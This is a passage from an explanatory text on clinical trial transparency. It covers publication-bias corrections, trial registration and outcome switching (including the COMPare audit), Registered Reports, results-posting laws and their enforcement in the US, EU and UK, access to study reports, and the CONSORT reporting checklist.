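Researchers can test the methods on simulated meta-analyses, where they know the true effect. Moreno and colleagues simulated 5,000 meta-analyses of clinical trials for each of 240 combinations of conditions. Several regression methods consistently did better than trim and fill. All the methods tended to do worse with fewer trials or more unexplained variation between them. Correcting only when an asymmetry test was significant was generally worse than always correcting.

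A newer comparison, *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2025), is less encouraging. It tested many methods on simulated data from four earlier studies. For almost every method, a significant corrected effect was nearly as likely when there was no true effect as when there was one, so it was very weak evidence that a true effect existed. Non-significant corrected effects were more informative. The p-uniform* method, which extends p-curve to include non-significant results, became erratic when few or none of those results had been published, as in the example of 12 trials.

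RoBMA was the only exception to the poor results for significant effects. František Bartoš, who also helped to develop RoBMA, warns in his paper that researchers tend to design simulations that favour their own methods. Using simulated data from other researchers' studies reduces that concern, although some of those data imitate regressions in economics rather than clinical trials. Simulations may also overstate how well all the methods perform. According to *Evaluating methods for testing publication bias in meta-analyses with confounding covariates*, earlier comparisons treated differences between studies as random, whereas small trials may differ from large ones systematically, for instance by enrolling sicker patients.

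### Using the corrections in a review

*Continuous vs. intermittent vancomycin infusion in critically ill patients*, a recent review of ways to give an antibiotic, shows how researchers commonly use these methods. For one outcome, Egger's test was significant, and the reviewers took this to confirm publication bias. They then used trim and fill to add four studies, which reduced the risk ratio from 2.13 to 1.89, and called the finding robust. Both conclusions go too far, because Egger's test detects asymmetry whatever its cause, and trim and fill can miss most of the bias.

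Reviewers do better to run several corrections that rest on different assumptions and report the whole range. For the antidepressants, that range would have been roughly 0.13 to 0.36, which includes the true figure, and doctors could have seen from it that 0.41 was probably too high. But without the FDA's data, no reviewer could have known which correction to believe. If even the lowest estimate is a worthwhile benefit, the missing studies may not matter much. The reviewer needs the unpublished results if the treatment appears to work under some corrections but not others.

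The methods are least useful for estimating harms. They assume that researchers are more likely to withhold non-significant results, but a company may prefer to withhold a significant increase in heart attacks, so a correction could move the estimate in the wrong direction. The methods also take the published figures as accurate, so they cannot correct for outcome switching, which added to the exaggeration in the antidepressant trials.

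These methods can therefore show that a literature deserves suspicion, but they can't replace a list of the trials that researchers started. In 1997, Egger and colleagues wrote that registering all trials and keeping a database of their results would solve the problem. They offered their test because they thought this was unlikely to become widespread in the foreseeable future.

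## Trial registration: recording the plan before the result

A trial register is a public database in which investigators describe a trial, ideally before the first participant joins. Reviewers can use it to find trials that researchers began but never published. Each entry also includes a dated record of the trial's primary outcome, so reviewers can check whether a paper has changed it.

If all forty teams in the knee-pain example had registered their trials, a reviewer who found 12 papers would know that 28 trials were missing, and how large they were. Even without the missing results, this would limit how far the published average could mislead the reviewer. If the missing trials had found no effect on average, the average of all forty would be 12/40 of the published 0.37, or 0.11. So unless the missing trials found harm on average, the drug has some benefit. *Trial Registration Numbers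 Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications* points out that the reviewer could also use the contact details in each entry to ask for the results.

### What an entry contains

WHO lists 24 items that an entry must include before a trial counts as fully registered. The table fills them in for the knee-pain trial, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registry and trial number | ClinicalTrials.gov, with a unique number |
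| Date of registration | 3 February 2025 |
| Other identifying numbers | The hospital's own protocol number |
| Sources of money or materials | A public research council; the manufacturer supplies the tablets |
| Primary sponsor | A university hospital |
| Secondary sponsors | None |
| Contacts for the public and for scientists (two items) | Email, telephone and postal addresses; name of the principal investigator |
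| Public title and scientific title (two items) | "Does drug X ease knee pain?"; the full title from the protocol |
| Countries of recruitment | United Kingdom |
| Condition | Osteoarthritis of the knee |
| Interventions | Drug X, one 50 mg tablet a day for 12 weeks; identical placebo tablet |
| Who can join | Adults aged 40 to 80 with knee pain for at least six months |
| Study type | Randomised, double-blind, two parallel groups |
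| First enrolment | 1 March 2025 |
| Sample size | 200 planned, none enrolled yet |
| Recruitment status | Pending |
| Primary outcome | Knee pain, patient's own rating from 0 to 100, at 12 weeks |
| Key secondary outcomes | Stiffness and walking speed at 12 weeks, knee pain at 4 weeks, each with its method of measurement |
| Ethics review | Approved 20 January 2025; committee's name and address |
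| Completion date | Blank until the last patient's last visit |
| Summary results | Blank until the trial ends |
| Plan to share individual patients' data | Yes, on request |

For each outcome, the WHO asks for a name, a method of measurement and a time. If an entry gave only "knee pain" and the investigators used three pain questionnaires at four visits, they could choose which of 12 results to report. If the drug had no effect and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

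The field for other identifying numbers helps people avoid counting the same trial more than once. SPIRIT, a guideline for writing trial protocols, uses the entry for a real trial run by a German research institute as its model. That trial has numbers from ClinicalTrials.gov and two other registries, so adding up the registries' totals without cross-checking would count it three times.

### From appeals to a condition of publication

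Simes (1986), in *Publication bias*, argued for an international trial register by comparing two analyses of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer. One pooled the published trials, and the other pooled the trials in a cancer register, published or not. Patients in the published trials lived longer on a combination of drugs than on a single drug, but the registered trials showed no clear difference. Investigators had registered those trials before they knew the results, so the results could not have influenced which ones Simes included.

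For most of the next two decades, supporters of registration relied on persuasion. In the late 1990s a group of medical editors announced *An amnesty for unpublished trials*, asking investigators to disclose trials they had never reported. Many investigators were not keen on registration. In a survey, *Do trialists endorse clinical trial registration?*, just under half supported it even as a voluntary scheme. A 1997 American law required the registration of trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases and created ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. Some companies registered their trials but entered "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name.

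In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud. He accused the company of using Study 329 to promote paroxetine for children and adolescents while withholding the results of less favourable trials. The company denied wrongdoing, but settled in August for $2.5 million and agreed to put summaries of its trial results online.

The following month the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include the editors of the *Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that they would consider a trial for publication only if its investigators had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September to register. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005)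 explained that the register had to be free to search, open to everyone and run not for profit. The editors adopted WHO's list, which then had 20 items, and said they would treat an entry with blank or uninformative fields as inadequate.

The rule succeeded where appeals had failed partly because it affected something investigators wanted. A paper in a leading journal helps a researcher's career and a company's sales, while registering a trial mainly helps other people. Requiring registration before the first patient joined mattered just as much. Nobody knows at that point how the trial will turn out, so an investigator who hopes to publish a good result has to register every trial that might produce one, including those that will disappoint.

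The editors also acted together. A journal that demanded registration alone risked losing good papers to its competitors, but that risk was much smaller once 11 journals had made the same demand on the same day. Other journals soon followed, including the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, which adopted the rule that same month. Its editorial, *Tackling Publication Bias and Selective Reporting in Health Informatics Research*, noted that people had been calling for compulsory registration for almost 20 years.

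Refusing to publish unregistered trials does not deter a sponsor who never meant to publish. In 2008 the World Medical Association added prospective registration to the Declaration of Helsinki, its statement of ethical principles for research on people. The declaration carries no penalty, but ethics committees consult it when deciding whether a trial may start, so it can influence trials that are never submitted to a journal.

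### Registrations since 2005

The editors' deadline immediately increased registration. Staff at ClinicalTrials.gov counted about 13,000 registrations in May 2005 and nearly 23,000 that October. Registration has since become routine, and *The Current Landscape of Clinical Trials* found 404,637 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov in March 2025.

Totals like these do not show what share of trials investigators register. *Registration of published randomized trials* combined 19 studies covering 5,144 published trials and estimated that the registered share rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Some of the unregistered trials had started before the rule, but the share was only 65% (95% confidence interval 50% to 78%) even among trials that began enrolling after 2005, so many journals were evidently still accepting unregistered trials.

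Some trials are registered only after they have started. Britain's Medical Research Council requires registration of the trials it funds, and all 175 trials in *Challenges for funders in monitoring compliance with policies on clinical trials registration* were registered. Of the 96 in the council's preferred registry, 39 were registered after the trial began. On-time registration improved from 22 of 44 trials in 2011–2013 to 28 of 44 in 2014–2015 and 7 of 8 in 2016–2017. A late entry still shows that the trial exists, but it is a much weaker record of the plan, because the investigators may have seen some of the data before naming their primary outcome.

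### Large heart trials before and after 2000

If registration prevents outcome switching, fewer trials should report success. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this change in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), an American government agency, funded them all. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication.

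Kaplan and Irvin suggest that registration could have caused the drop by stopping investigators from choosing which outcome to emphasize after seeing the results. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If investigators had been free to lead with those measures, almost half the trials might have looked positive, which is not far below the earlier rate. Unpublished trials are unlikely to explain the drop, because nearly all trials of this size are published. Harder comparisons with other active treatments don't explain it either, since the share of trials using a placebo barely changed (60% and 64%).

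But other things also changed around 2000, and the comparison cannot separate their effects from those of registration, because every later trial had registered and no earlier one had. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. The NHLBI took a direct part in running nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. About half of the earlier trials, but only 4 of the later ones, had a primary outcome such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can change more easily than it can prevent deaths.

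That last difference does not explain much. Among trials whose primary outcome was death, heart attack or a similar event, the share finding a benefit still fell, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 by a rough classification of Kaplan and Irvin's list. But in three of the seven early successes, the primary outcome was death from any cause. Investigators are unlikely to have chosen that outcome by searching their data for a favourable result, so some of the early successes were probably real gains that later trials could not repeat.

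Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of them must have registered after patients had joined. Registration could have restrained these investigators only if they registered before they saw the results. Kaplan and Irvin say that their study cannot establish cause. Registration may well account for part of the drop, but these trials cannot show how much.

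### Checking papers against the plan

Comparing papers with their registry entries and protocols gives more direct evidence, and it shows that outcome switching has continued despite registration. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 27 studies that made such comparisons. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of the 27 examined whether the changes affected statistical significance, and in half of their trials the switch favoured significant results.

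Goldacre and colleagues then tried to correct the record as new papers came out. They examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. For each trial, they checked every outcome listed in a protocol dated before the trial began against the paper. If they couldn't find such a protocol, they used the registry entry as it stood before the trial began. They counted an outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change. Whenever they found an undeclared discrepancy, they sent the journal a short letter for publication.

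| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 74 of 97 | 58 | 23 |

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a letter. That figure makes the reporting look worse than it was, because the trials had named an average of about 12 secondary outcomes each, and omitting just one was enough to require a letter. Thirteen trials (19%) had failed to report a primary outcome at all. Still, the papers omitted 45% of the planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without saying so, more than five per trial.

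The editors' replies show why a public record had not been enough. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to print every planned outcome, although their papers included unplanned ones. *JAMA* added that inaccurate entries were more a matter for the people who oversee the registries. The *New England Journal* said that any interested reader could compare a paper with its registry entry, which had taken Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. It also denied ever having required authors to follow CONSORT, the reporting guideline under which they should declare changed outcomes, although CONSORT's organisers listed the journal as a supporter. The *Lancet* printed most of the letters, after an average delay of 150 days, but its editors never said whether they thought the outcomes had been misreported. Only one of the 58 letters led to a formal correction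 of a trial's outcomes, in the *BMJ*.

Some of the editors' objections had more substance. The *Annals* editors wrote that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship", since investigators sometimes choose a poor outcome and replace it with good reason. They also preferred the final protocol to an older registry entry. If investigators change an outcome while they are still blind to which patients are taking the drug, the results cannot have influenced the choice, yet Goldacre and colleagues' method would count the change as an error unless the paper declared it. But readers cannot tell whether a change was innocent or self-serving if the paper doesn't mention it. Declaring a change takes one sentence, and the papers declared only 14% of their new outcomes.

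The *New England Journal* also gave reporters a list of six supposed errors in the team's assessment of one hepatitis C trial. The journal was wrong about at least one of them, because it had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment. Goldacre and colleagues know of two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies they recorded. They had put all their coding sheets online, where authors and editors could look for more.

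### Registered Reports

A journal can still reject a paper on a properly registered trial because the result is dull. A Registered Report prevents this. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before collecting data, and reviewers criticise the plan while the researchers can still improve it. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the result, whatever it is, provided the researchers follow the plan.

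The modern format comes mainly from psychology, although a parapsychology journal tried something similar decades earlier. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) trace the format to a 2012 proposal and describe the incentive it was meant to remove. When journals favour striking results, an ambitious researcher gains more by running many small studies and reporting the most persuasive than by running one large study that may be inconclusive.

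Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for the first hypothesis they tested, compared with 44% of the Registered Reports.

It is hard to see how a field could honestly reach 96%. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies large enough to detect a real effect 80% of the time would support only 80% of them. If half the hypotheses were true, such studies would support about 43% (80% of the true half, plus the 5% of the false half that would pass by chance), which is close to the rate in the Registered Reports.

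Bias may not explain the whole gap, because researchers may use the format for different questions. In an early special issue, *Registered Reports*, all 15 articles repeated well-known experiments in social psychology, and people often repeat a study because they doubt its result. In 2019, Schäfer and Schwarz compared psychology papers with and without any form of preregistration and found a smaller gap, 64% with it and 79% without. Preregistration means publicly fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, as trial registration does in medicine. The journal can usually still decide whether to publish after the result is known.

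### Objections

Vague entries are the oldest complaint about registries. In May 2005, De Angelis and colleagues objected to entries that identified the treatment only as an "investigational drug". Years later, Goldacre and colleagues found a trial with three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol from the same period. Investigators who can choose among three plans are hardly more constrained than those who have none. A registry can prevent some of this by rejecting any outcome that lacks a method of measurement or a date, but somebody has to read the entries, and a reviewer will find conflicting ones only by comparing them.

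If journals do not check papers against the registry, an investigator can register one outcome and publish another at little risk. The exchange with the five journals suggests that this is largely true at the time of publication. But the registry entry stays public, so a systematic reviewer can compare it with the paper years later. Only 29 of the 67 trials in COMPare had a publicly available pre-trial protocol. For most of the others, nobody outside the trial could have noticed a changed outcome without the registry.

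Companies worried that registration would reveal their plans to competitors, and researchers worried that it would delay early work meant to find out what is worth testing. The editors at first exempted trials that mainly studied toxicity or how the body handles a drug. They let each journal decide about other exploratory trials, and authors who had not registered had to justify not registering. In 2007 the editors adopted a broader definition that included early trials. Researchers who register a trial can still explore their data. If they notice an unexpected effect on stiffness, they can report it, as long as the paper makes clear that they hadn't planned to test for it.

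Habibzadeh (2011), in *Clinical trial registration*, pointed out that the rule can work against the editors' aim of making every trial public. It requires them to reject a finished trial that nobody registered, which may leave its results unpublished. An editor could instead publish the trial with a warning that its outcomes have no dated record. This would keep patients' data from going to waste, but if journals did it routinely, investigators would have less reason to register their next trial.

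## Laws that require results to be posted, and how they are enforced

A registry entry shows that a trial exists, but it can omit the results. In the knee-pain example, a reviewer could learn from a registry that 28 trials were missing, but could not correct the published average without their results. The journal editors' rule did not solve this problem, because it put no pressure on a sponsor who did not want to publish.

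Results posting means putting a trial's summary results in a public registry, whether or not a journal publishes them. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which the US Congress passed after the rofecoxib affair, required it for many trials. The government did not issue the detailed regulations, called the Final Rule, until September 2016, and they took effect in January 2017.

### What American law requires

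The law covers trials of drugs, biological products and devices that the FDA regulates, if the trial has some connection with the United States, such as a hospital there that enrols patients. *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (Gottfried, 2026) gives the main exceptions as Phase 1 trials, which test a drug's safety and dose in a small number of people, and small feasibility studies of devices.

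If the law covered the knee-pain trial, its sponsor would have to post results within one year after the last measurement of the primary outcome. It would report in tables how many patients started and finished in each group, their ages and other characteristics, their pain scores at twelve weeks, the results for each secondary outcome, side effects, and deaths from any cause. The Final Rule also requires the sponsor to post the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, so readers can compare the posted outcomes with the planned ones.

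Staff at the National Library of Medicine, which runs ClinicalTrials.gov, check the posted results tables for obvious errors. Nobody peer-reviews the tables, but they are often more complete than a journal article. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov and Published in Journals* (Riveros et al., 2013) compared the tables with the journal articles for 202 trials. The tables had complete information on serious adverse events for 99% of the trials, and the articles had it for 63%.

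A company seeking approval for a new drug, or for a new use of an old one, can certify that it is doing so and delay posting results for up to two more years. If the FDA approves the product sooner, the company has 30 days to post them. Doctors should then be able to see the results at about the time they can first prescribe the drug. Other sponsors can ask for an extension if they have a good reason.

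The 2007 Act required results only for products the FDA had approved. The Final Rule extended this requirement to products that never reach the market, because results for an abandoned drug such as lorcainide may reveal a danger in similar drugs that doctors still prescribe.

### Warnings without fines

According to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020), the FDA sends a sponsor two notices before deciding whether to seek a fine. The sponsor has 30 days to respond to the first, called a pre-notice, and another 30 days after the second, a formal notice of noncompliance.

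| Step | What it involves | Number so far |
|---|---|---|
| Informal message | A request to comply voluntarily | More than 2,200 recipients, March 2026 |
| Pre-notice | A letter describing a possible violation | 232 from 2013 to April 2026 |
| Notice of noncompliance | A public finding that the sponsor broke the law | 8 by July 2026, and apparently 2 more that October |
| Fine | Up to $10,000 for the violations in a case, plus up to $10,000 for each further day | None |

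The count of pre-notices comes from *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026). The FDA issued its first formal notice in 2021, fourteen years after the Act, to Acceleron Pharma over an abandoned cancer drug. According to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*, the company had published the results behind a journal's paywall in 2019 but added them to the registry only when the FDA threatened a fine. Another notice went to Ocugen over an eye drug that had failed in a Phase 3 trial, the large kind that companies run before seeking approval. Ocugen posted the results within the 30 days allowed.

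The FDA's formal notices seem to work. Its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page shows a follow-up letter in six of the first eight cases, and the letter to an Italian foundation confirms that the foundation had dealt with the problem. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, describes the notices as highly successful. But the FDA sent so few that a sponsor who ignored the law had little reason to expect one.

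DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, measured compliance under this light enforcement. Of the first 4,209 trials due to report under the Final Rule, sponsors had posted results for 41% on time and for 64% by September 2019. Compliance had stopped improving by mid-2018.

The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. An independent tracker put the share at 21.5%, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) by TranspariMED, a campaign for trial transparency. TranspariMED blames such discrepancies on the law's wording, because the FDA has to search each trial's files to establish whether the law applies.

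Both figures look better than the 36% missing in 2019, but some of the improvement is because sponsors of the older trials have had years longer to post their results. A result posted five years late counts the same as one posted on time, so the figures cannot show whether sponsors have become more punctual.

### The messages of March 2026

On 30 March 2026 the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Some recipients had submitted results that were still going through the National Library of Medicine's quality checks. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said companies were too often suppressing unfavourable results.

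Lawyers who advise companies give a more innocent explanation for missing results. Wicks and Clissold mostly see missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. In *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026), two other lawyers say that researchers often do not know about the requirement, or think only about publishing in a journal. These lawyers have an interest in presenting their clients well, but the pattern of missing results partly supports them. DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of complying were about three times those of universities, hospitals and other non-government sponsors. Tidmarsh, in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, also reports that large companies generally do better than academic medical centres, and points to their specialised regulatory departments.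 If concealment were the main cause, one would expect the sponsors with the most money at stake to do worst. Some companies with good overall records may still be hiding particular results.

If most sponsors are merely disorganised, a reminder should help. Maruani, Boutron and colleagues (2014) tested this in a randomised trial, *Impact of sending email reminders of the legal requirement for posting results on ClinicalTrials.gov*. After six months, results had been posted for 24% of the overdue trials whose investigators had received reminders, compared with 14% of the others. A similar effect in 2026 would add about 300 of the 3,000 missing results. The FDA's messages might have a larger effect because they came from the regulator.

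Little evidence is available on what followed. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, a reprint of an article from the magazine Undark, later reported that the tracker's share of missing results was about 20%. That is too close to May's 21.5% to show a clear effect, and it suggests that most of the missing results had still not appeared. TranspariMED plans to obtain the list of recipients, check which have posted results, and publish the names of those that have not.

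The FDA has continued to send formal letters. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported that two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received them in October. But the agency has not said whether it will repeat the mass emails. Nicholas DeVito, who helps run the tracker, worries that the emails were a one-off. Jennifer Miller, a Yale bioethicist, wants the FDA to check whether the results appear and to fine sponsors where warranted.

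The FDA has rejected calls for routine fines. UAEM formally petitioned for them, and Pink Sheet's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to impose penalties, citing its discretion. Daily fines can begin only after a sponsor has ignored a formal notice for 30 days, so the FDA would have had to send thousands of notices before it could collect anything like the sum campaigners often say the government has lost. The tracker puts that sum at more than $120 billion.

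The government can also put pressure on sponsors without a lengthy penalty case. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* (2026) explains that companies submitting certain marketing applications must certify that they have complied with the registry rules, and that knowingly making a false statement is a crime. For academic researchers, the government can withhold grants. Like the journal editors' rule, both measures affect something the sponsor wants.

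### Europe and the United Kingdom

Under European guidelines issued in 2012, sponsors were supposed to post results within a year of a trial's end, or within six months for trials in children. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, found that 49.5% of the 7,274 trials due to report had posted results. Commercial sponsors had posted results for 68% of their trials, while universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors had done so for 11%. Many entries had missing or contradictory completion dates, so the researchers could not tell whether those trials were due.

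The European Medicines Agency could not fine anyone for failing to post results, so it sent reminders. Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem* reports that posting then rose substantially, even for very old trials, and rose most in countries where national regulators also sent reminders. The larger rise in those countries makes it more likely that the reminders helped, although the countries may have differed in other ways.

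The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since January 2022, turned the guidelines into law. Sponsors must submit a summary of results and a plain-language version to a new portal within a year of a trial's end. If they apply to market the drug, they must also submit the clinical study report within 30 days of the decision. Each member state sets its own penalties. The portal at first let sponsors postpone the publication of some documents for up to seven years, but the European Medicines Agency removed that option in 2024. Early compliance seems poor. Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, found that about half of trials missed the deadline for results, though his study had not yet been peer reviewed when Undark described it.

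The United Kingdom amended its clinical trial regulations in 2025. From 28 April 2026, the new rules require sponsors to register trials, publish a summary of results within 12 months of a trial's end, and offer participants an account of the findings that they can understand. A trial that ended on the first day of the new rules would have until April 2027 to report, so there is little evidence yet on whether sponsors comply.

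### Naming universities and companies

The American tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists each overdue trial with its sponsor and the number of days it is late, and ranks the sponsors. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford built it because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance. A similar site for Europe appeared alongside the 2018 study.

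In 2019 the chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee used such a list when writing to British universities with overdue results, and warned that the committee might call them to explain themselves. Several that had posted almost nothing cleared much of their backlog over the next few years. Campaigners and regulators were also pressing them, so the effect of publishing their names can't be separated from the effect of that pressure.

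The evidence for companies is more mixed. Miller leads the Good Pharma Scorecard, which ranks drug companies on transparency. For an early version, her team showed large companies their draft scores, and a few changed their data-sharing policies before the scorecard was published. But her work now suggests that transparency may be getting worse. A low ranking probably matters more to a company that wants a good reputation than to a small one that few doctors have heard of.

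### Opening the regulators' files

Posted summaries leave out much of what a full clinical study report contains, including the detail that let the Cochrane team question the oseltamivir trials. In 2013, Ben Goldacre, the BMJ, the charity Sense about Science and others launched the AllTrials campaign, which therefore asked for full reports as well as registration and summary results. The campaign covered past trials too, because most drugs in use reached the market before the new laws. GlaxoSmithKline signed up within weeks of the launch.

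The European Medicines Agency had already begun releasing trial reports on request in 2010, after a dispute over two weight-loss drugs. In 2007 Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen, of the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen, asked for the trial reports on both drugs. The agency refused, arguing mainly that release would harm the manufacturers' commercial interests. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who inspected the documents, found no commercial secrets in them, and criticised the refusal, and the agency gave way.

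Under a policy that took effect in 2015, the European Medicines Agency also began to publish clinical trial reports without waiting for a request. It put the first ones online in October 2016 but suspended most publication in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. It kept publishing reports on COVID-19 products and resumed with other new drugs in September 2023. For most drugs approved during the suspension, reviewers had to request the reports and wait.

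The FDA has never published study reports routinely. A pilot it began in 2018 had covered only one drug when it ended in 2020. In July 2025, the agency released more than 200 complete response letters, in which it tells a company why it will not approve a drug in its current form. That September it released 89 more and promised to publish new ones promptly. These letters partly fill a gap in the FDA's public record, which has always been fullest for drugs it approves.

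Before then, outsiders usually had to rely on the company's account of a rejection. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026) cites a 2015 analysis in which companies had not disclosed 85% of the safety and efficacy problems the FDA raised. Seven letters mentioned more deaths among treated patients, but a matching press release disclosed this in only one case. An investment analyst told BioSpace that companies can't easily misstate the reasons for a rejection if anyone can read the letter (*FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*).

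The FDA's policy of posting drug rejection letters has been unstable. The agency paused it in April 2026 after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed drug company. It posted 14 more letters in July (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*, 2026) and included the letters in a plan for greater openness on 2 October. Six weeks later, releases seemed to have stopped again (Liu, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, 2026). The FDA has sought a new rule and an act of Congress to give the practice a firmer legal basis. European practice is more settled. The European Medicines Agency publishes a short account of a refusal on the Friday after the meeting, and the full documents two weeks after the final decision, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills News.

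### Trade secrets and patients' privacy

Companies object that releasing a study report shows competitors how to design a successful trial, and that a rival might use the report to win approval in a country where the data have no legal protection. In 2013, AbbVie and InterMune persuaded a European court to temporarily block the release of their reports. PTC Therapeutics later fought the release of a report on its drug for a muscle-wasting disease after another company requested it. The EU's highest court ruled against PTC in 2020, holding that study reports are not confidential by default and that a company must explain how disclosing particular passages would harm it.

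That test seems reasonable, because some passages contain secrets, such as how a company manufactures the drug, but a count of heart attacks is not a secret. The American petition complained more narrowly that the FDA had published letters without fully removing confidential details, and said it should involve companies more before release. Capricor, whose cell therapy the FDA had rejected, said that the agency had misread its data and published the letter without warning. Giving companies a short deadline to propose deletions and publish a reply would meet most of these concerns.

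Posting summary results raises few privacy concerns, because they give totals for groups of patients. Full study reports are more sensitive, because they may describe one patient's age, illness and treatment day by day. Readers might recognise a patient with a rare disease from these details, even without a name. The European Medicines Agency therefore requires companies to anonymise reports before publication, usually by deleting such details.

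Those deletions can remove evidence that reviewers need, such as the case history that revealed an uncounted hospital admission in the oseltamivir trials. To let independent researchers check such details, regulators or companies could show them the complete records under a confidentiality agreement that protects patients' identities but allows the researchers to publish their findings.

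## CONSORT and other reporting guidelines

A sponsor can register a trial on time and post its results, and still publish a paper that leaves out what readers need to judge the trial. Suppose the paper on the knee-pain trial says only that the investigators randomised 200 patients and that the drug significantly reduced pain. Readers cannot tell whether to believe the result, because they don't know how the investigators allocated the patients, how many dropped out, or which measure of pain was the primary outcome.

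A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a research report must state so that readers can judge it. The guideline for randomised trials is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials). *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the current version, which has 30 items and a diagram of what happened to the participants. It quotes the statistician Douglas Altman, one of CONSORT's founders, who wrote that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done".

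### Unclear allocation and larger effects

Randomisation prevents bias only if the person enrolling patients does not know which treatment comes next. Keeping this secret is called allocation concealment. Some trials do this with numbered, sealed envelopes, but a doctor who believes in the drug might hold the next envelope up to a lamp, see a placebo assignment, and save it for a patient who looks unlikely to improve.

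Suppose this happens in the knee-pain trial, but the drug does nothing. Ten patients whose final pain scores will be 20 points above average go into the placebo group instead of the drug group, and ten average patients take their places in the drug group. The placebo group's average rises by 2 points and the drug group's falls by 2. The useless drug appears to lower pain by 4 points, as much as the effective drug in the original example.

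Doctors in a trial can sometimes predict which treatment the next patient will receive. Many trials allocate patients in blocks so that, for example, two of every four receive the drug. If the trial is not blinded, anyone who has seen the first three assignments in a block knows the fourth. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the manual for the checklist, cites a study of 179 unblinded trials in which small blocks were associated with tampering.

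The manual also cites several studies in which trials with inadequate or unclear concealment found larger effects than trials that described adequate concealment. *Influence of Reported Study Design Characteristics on Intervention Effect Estimates* (Savović and colleagues, 2012) found that odds ratios were exaggerated by about 7% on average, mainly in trials with subjective outcomes, such as pain. That average probably understates the effect of poor concealment, because protocols show that some of the "unclear" trials had concealed the allocation properly but had not been reported as doing so. But investigators who are careless about concealment may be careless in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

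### The 2025 checklist

| Group | Items | What the paper must give |
|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 1 | The word "randomised" in the title; a structured summary |
| Open science | 2–5 | Registration number and date; where to find the protocol, analysis plan, patient data and code; funding and conflicts of interest |
| Introduction | 6–7 | Reasons for the trial; its objectives for both benefits and harms |
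| Methods | 8–21 | Design, changes to the protocol, eligibility, treatments, outcomes, sample size, randomisation, blinding and statistics |
| Results | 22–28 | Participant flow, dates, treatment actually delivered, patients' characteristics, results for every outcome, harms and extra analyses |
| Discussion | 29–30 | An interpretation consistent with the results; limitations |

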